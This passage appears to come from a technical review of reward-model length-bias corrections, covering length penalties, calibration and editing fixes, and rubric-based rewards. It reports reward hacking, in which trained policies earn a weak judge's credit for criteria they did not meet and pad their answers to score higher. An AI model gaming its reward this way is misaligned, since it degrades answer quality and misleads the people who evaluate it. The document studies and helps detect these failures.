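Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the decline at λ = 8. The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

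The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Someone who considered 4 points too small to matter would call this overcorrection. The researchers also didn't test whether the reward model gave more credit for confidence in the trained policies' answers, which would have been more direct evidence of substitution.

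The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling error for a single run of 1,000 questions is only about three points either way, so the four runs must have differed considerably.

The length penalty may simply have been too strong at λ = 8. At λ = 4, the average length was close to the starting model's 192 tokens, and the loss of accuracy was within the margin of error. But the data also fit the researchers' view that λ = 4 was already having a similar effect, and that four runs were too few to establish it.

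The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, which the researchers measured by how often a policy abandoned its answer when the user questioned it. Other models may develop different side effects. Miao and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests.

### Two published corrections on five reward models

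The researchers also tested two existing corrections, Huang and colleagues' calibration of the scores and Fein and colleagues' edit to the reward model's internal state. Fein is also an author of the paper reporting this test. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts.

Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length, the usual measure of length bias, from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table gives the correlation within each prompt and the length-controlled win rate of answers picked with the corrected scores against answers picked with the original ones.

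| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, edited | Win rate, calibrated (%) | Win rate, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

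After calibration, four of the five models tended to favour the shorter answers to a prompt, and three relied on length more heavily than before. On school mathematics problems, all five calibrated models instead favoured longer solutions, and the share of problems that AllenAI-Llama-8B got right fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

This is good evidence that a correction can pass a test that pools answers across prompts and still fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n compares. It doesn't show that the correction replaced length bias with another bias, because the researchers tracked no feature but length. The changes in win rate after calibration were also small, and the researchers used the default calibration strength, which developers can adjust.

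The edit brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation almost to zero, but also produced the lowest win rate in the table. This model is the strongest evidence there that reducing length bias does not necessarily produce better answers.

### Thirty published corrections

The paper surveys 30 works on correcting reward models or similar training methods. Twelve report that the policy improved. Five include a setting where it got worse, though for two of these the only evidence comes from the new tests of calibration and editing. The other 13 don't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 tracked enough other features to show success as the paper defines it, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

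The measure used to show an improvement may not detect a correction's side effects. A developer who tested the λ = 8 policies only on MMLU would have concluded that the penalty was harmless. A missing measurement doesn't mean that a correction failed, however. The twelve improvements came from a variety of methods and models, and a correction can be worth using despite a side effect.

The paper's standard counts another feature as unchanged if the change is within sampling error, so a small study can miss a side effect that a larger one would detect. A developer should therefore report the smallest change the study could have detected.

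### Rubrics can reward length too

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics are harder to exploit than a single learned score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a language model judged the answer to meet. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models as a reference panel.

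With the weak judge, the policy learned to get credit for criteria it hadn't met. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met in the medical runs, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, about a fifth of the false credits were a small-scale version of the off-task error: they went to text that was on the right general topic but didn't make the required point.

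The stronger judge didn't prevent a different problem: the trained medical policy beat the starting model only when the panel used the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its answers also became much longer. Language model judges usually favour longer answers, if anything, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more convincing.

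Mahmoud and colleagues traced this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% went to criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to make more factual claims. The evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

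A rubric that adds up points can reward padding even if it includes a rule against it. Suppose a rubric has nine facts and one rule against padding, each worth a point. If three extra paragraphs supply two more of the facts but break the rule, the score rises by one point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem: an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A strict gate prevents this for any criterion it covers.

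*Eat Your Precision* (2026) keeps the sum but changes the weights. Its judge raises the weight of each rule against unwanted content until the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more of the related presence criteria. In the example, the rule against padding would need to be worth at least two points, and the extra paragraphs would then not raise the score.

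If programmed checks only enter an average, high scores on other parts can still make up for a failed check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric score, an overall quality score and the share of programmed checks that an answer passes. With equal weights, an answer that breaks the prompt's only checkable limit but scores 0.9 on the other two parts gets 0.60, while a compliant answer that scores 0.35 on both gets 0.57. Training on this kind of reward raised Qwen3-4B's average over five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1, but benchmark averages don't show what else changed in the answers.

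A developer who replaced a length-biased reward model with a rubric made mostly of presence criteria could easily end up with long answers again. The results above aren't strictly bias substitution, though, because nobody was correcting an earlier reward.

### A policy trained with Rubric-RM

Most AlpacaEval instructions set no length limit for Rubric-RM's gatekeeper to enforce. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on pairs that Rubric-RM had labelled. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose 13.5 points, from 33.5% to 47.0%. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal answer lengths, rose only 5.1 points, from 36.2% to 41.3%.

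Controlling for length raised the win rate by 2.7 points before training but lowered it by 5.7 points afterwards. When a judge favours length, this adjustment normally raises the win rate of a model whose answers are shorter than the baseline's and lowers that of a model whose answers are longer. The reversal suggests that the policy went from writing shorter answers than the baseline to writing longer ones, and that much of the gain in the raw win rate came from the extra length.

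That is an inference from win rates. Comparing average answer lengths before and after training would test it directly, though some of the added length might be useful detail. The 5.1 points that remain suggest the policy also improved in other ways.

### Evidence a correction should report

A developer who claims to have removed a bias should use the corrected scores in best-of-n sampling or a short training run and compare the results with those from the original scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. The developer should also measure any correlation between score and length both within each prompt and across all prompts pooled together.

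The comparison should cover length, confidence and sycophancy together. Formatting and refusals are also worth adding, because reward models often score some formats higher and a length penalty may encourage refusals. Finding no new bias in the tested features would not rule out bias in others. The developer should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, because a change in scale can alter training without affecting accuracy.

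Developers need a measure of correctness that doesn't share the reward's gaps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a useful check for rubric-based training. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. But both judges apply the same rubric, so the comparison can't reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical experiment, the panel objected to the longer answers only when it judged without the rubric. For factual questions, a developer can compare the policy's answers with known correct ones, and should include questions without answer options, because the length penalty did its damage on those.
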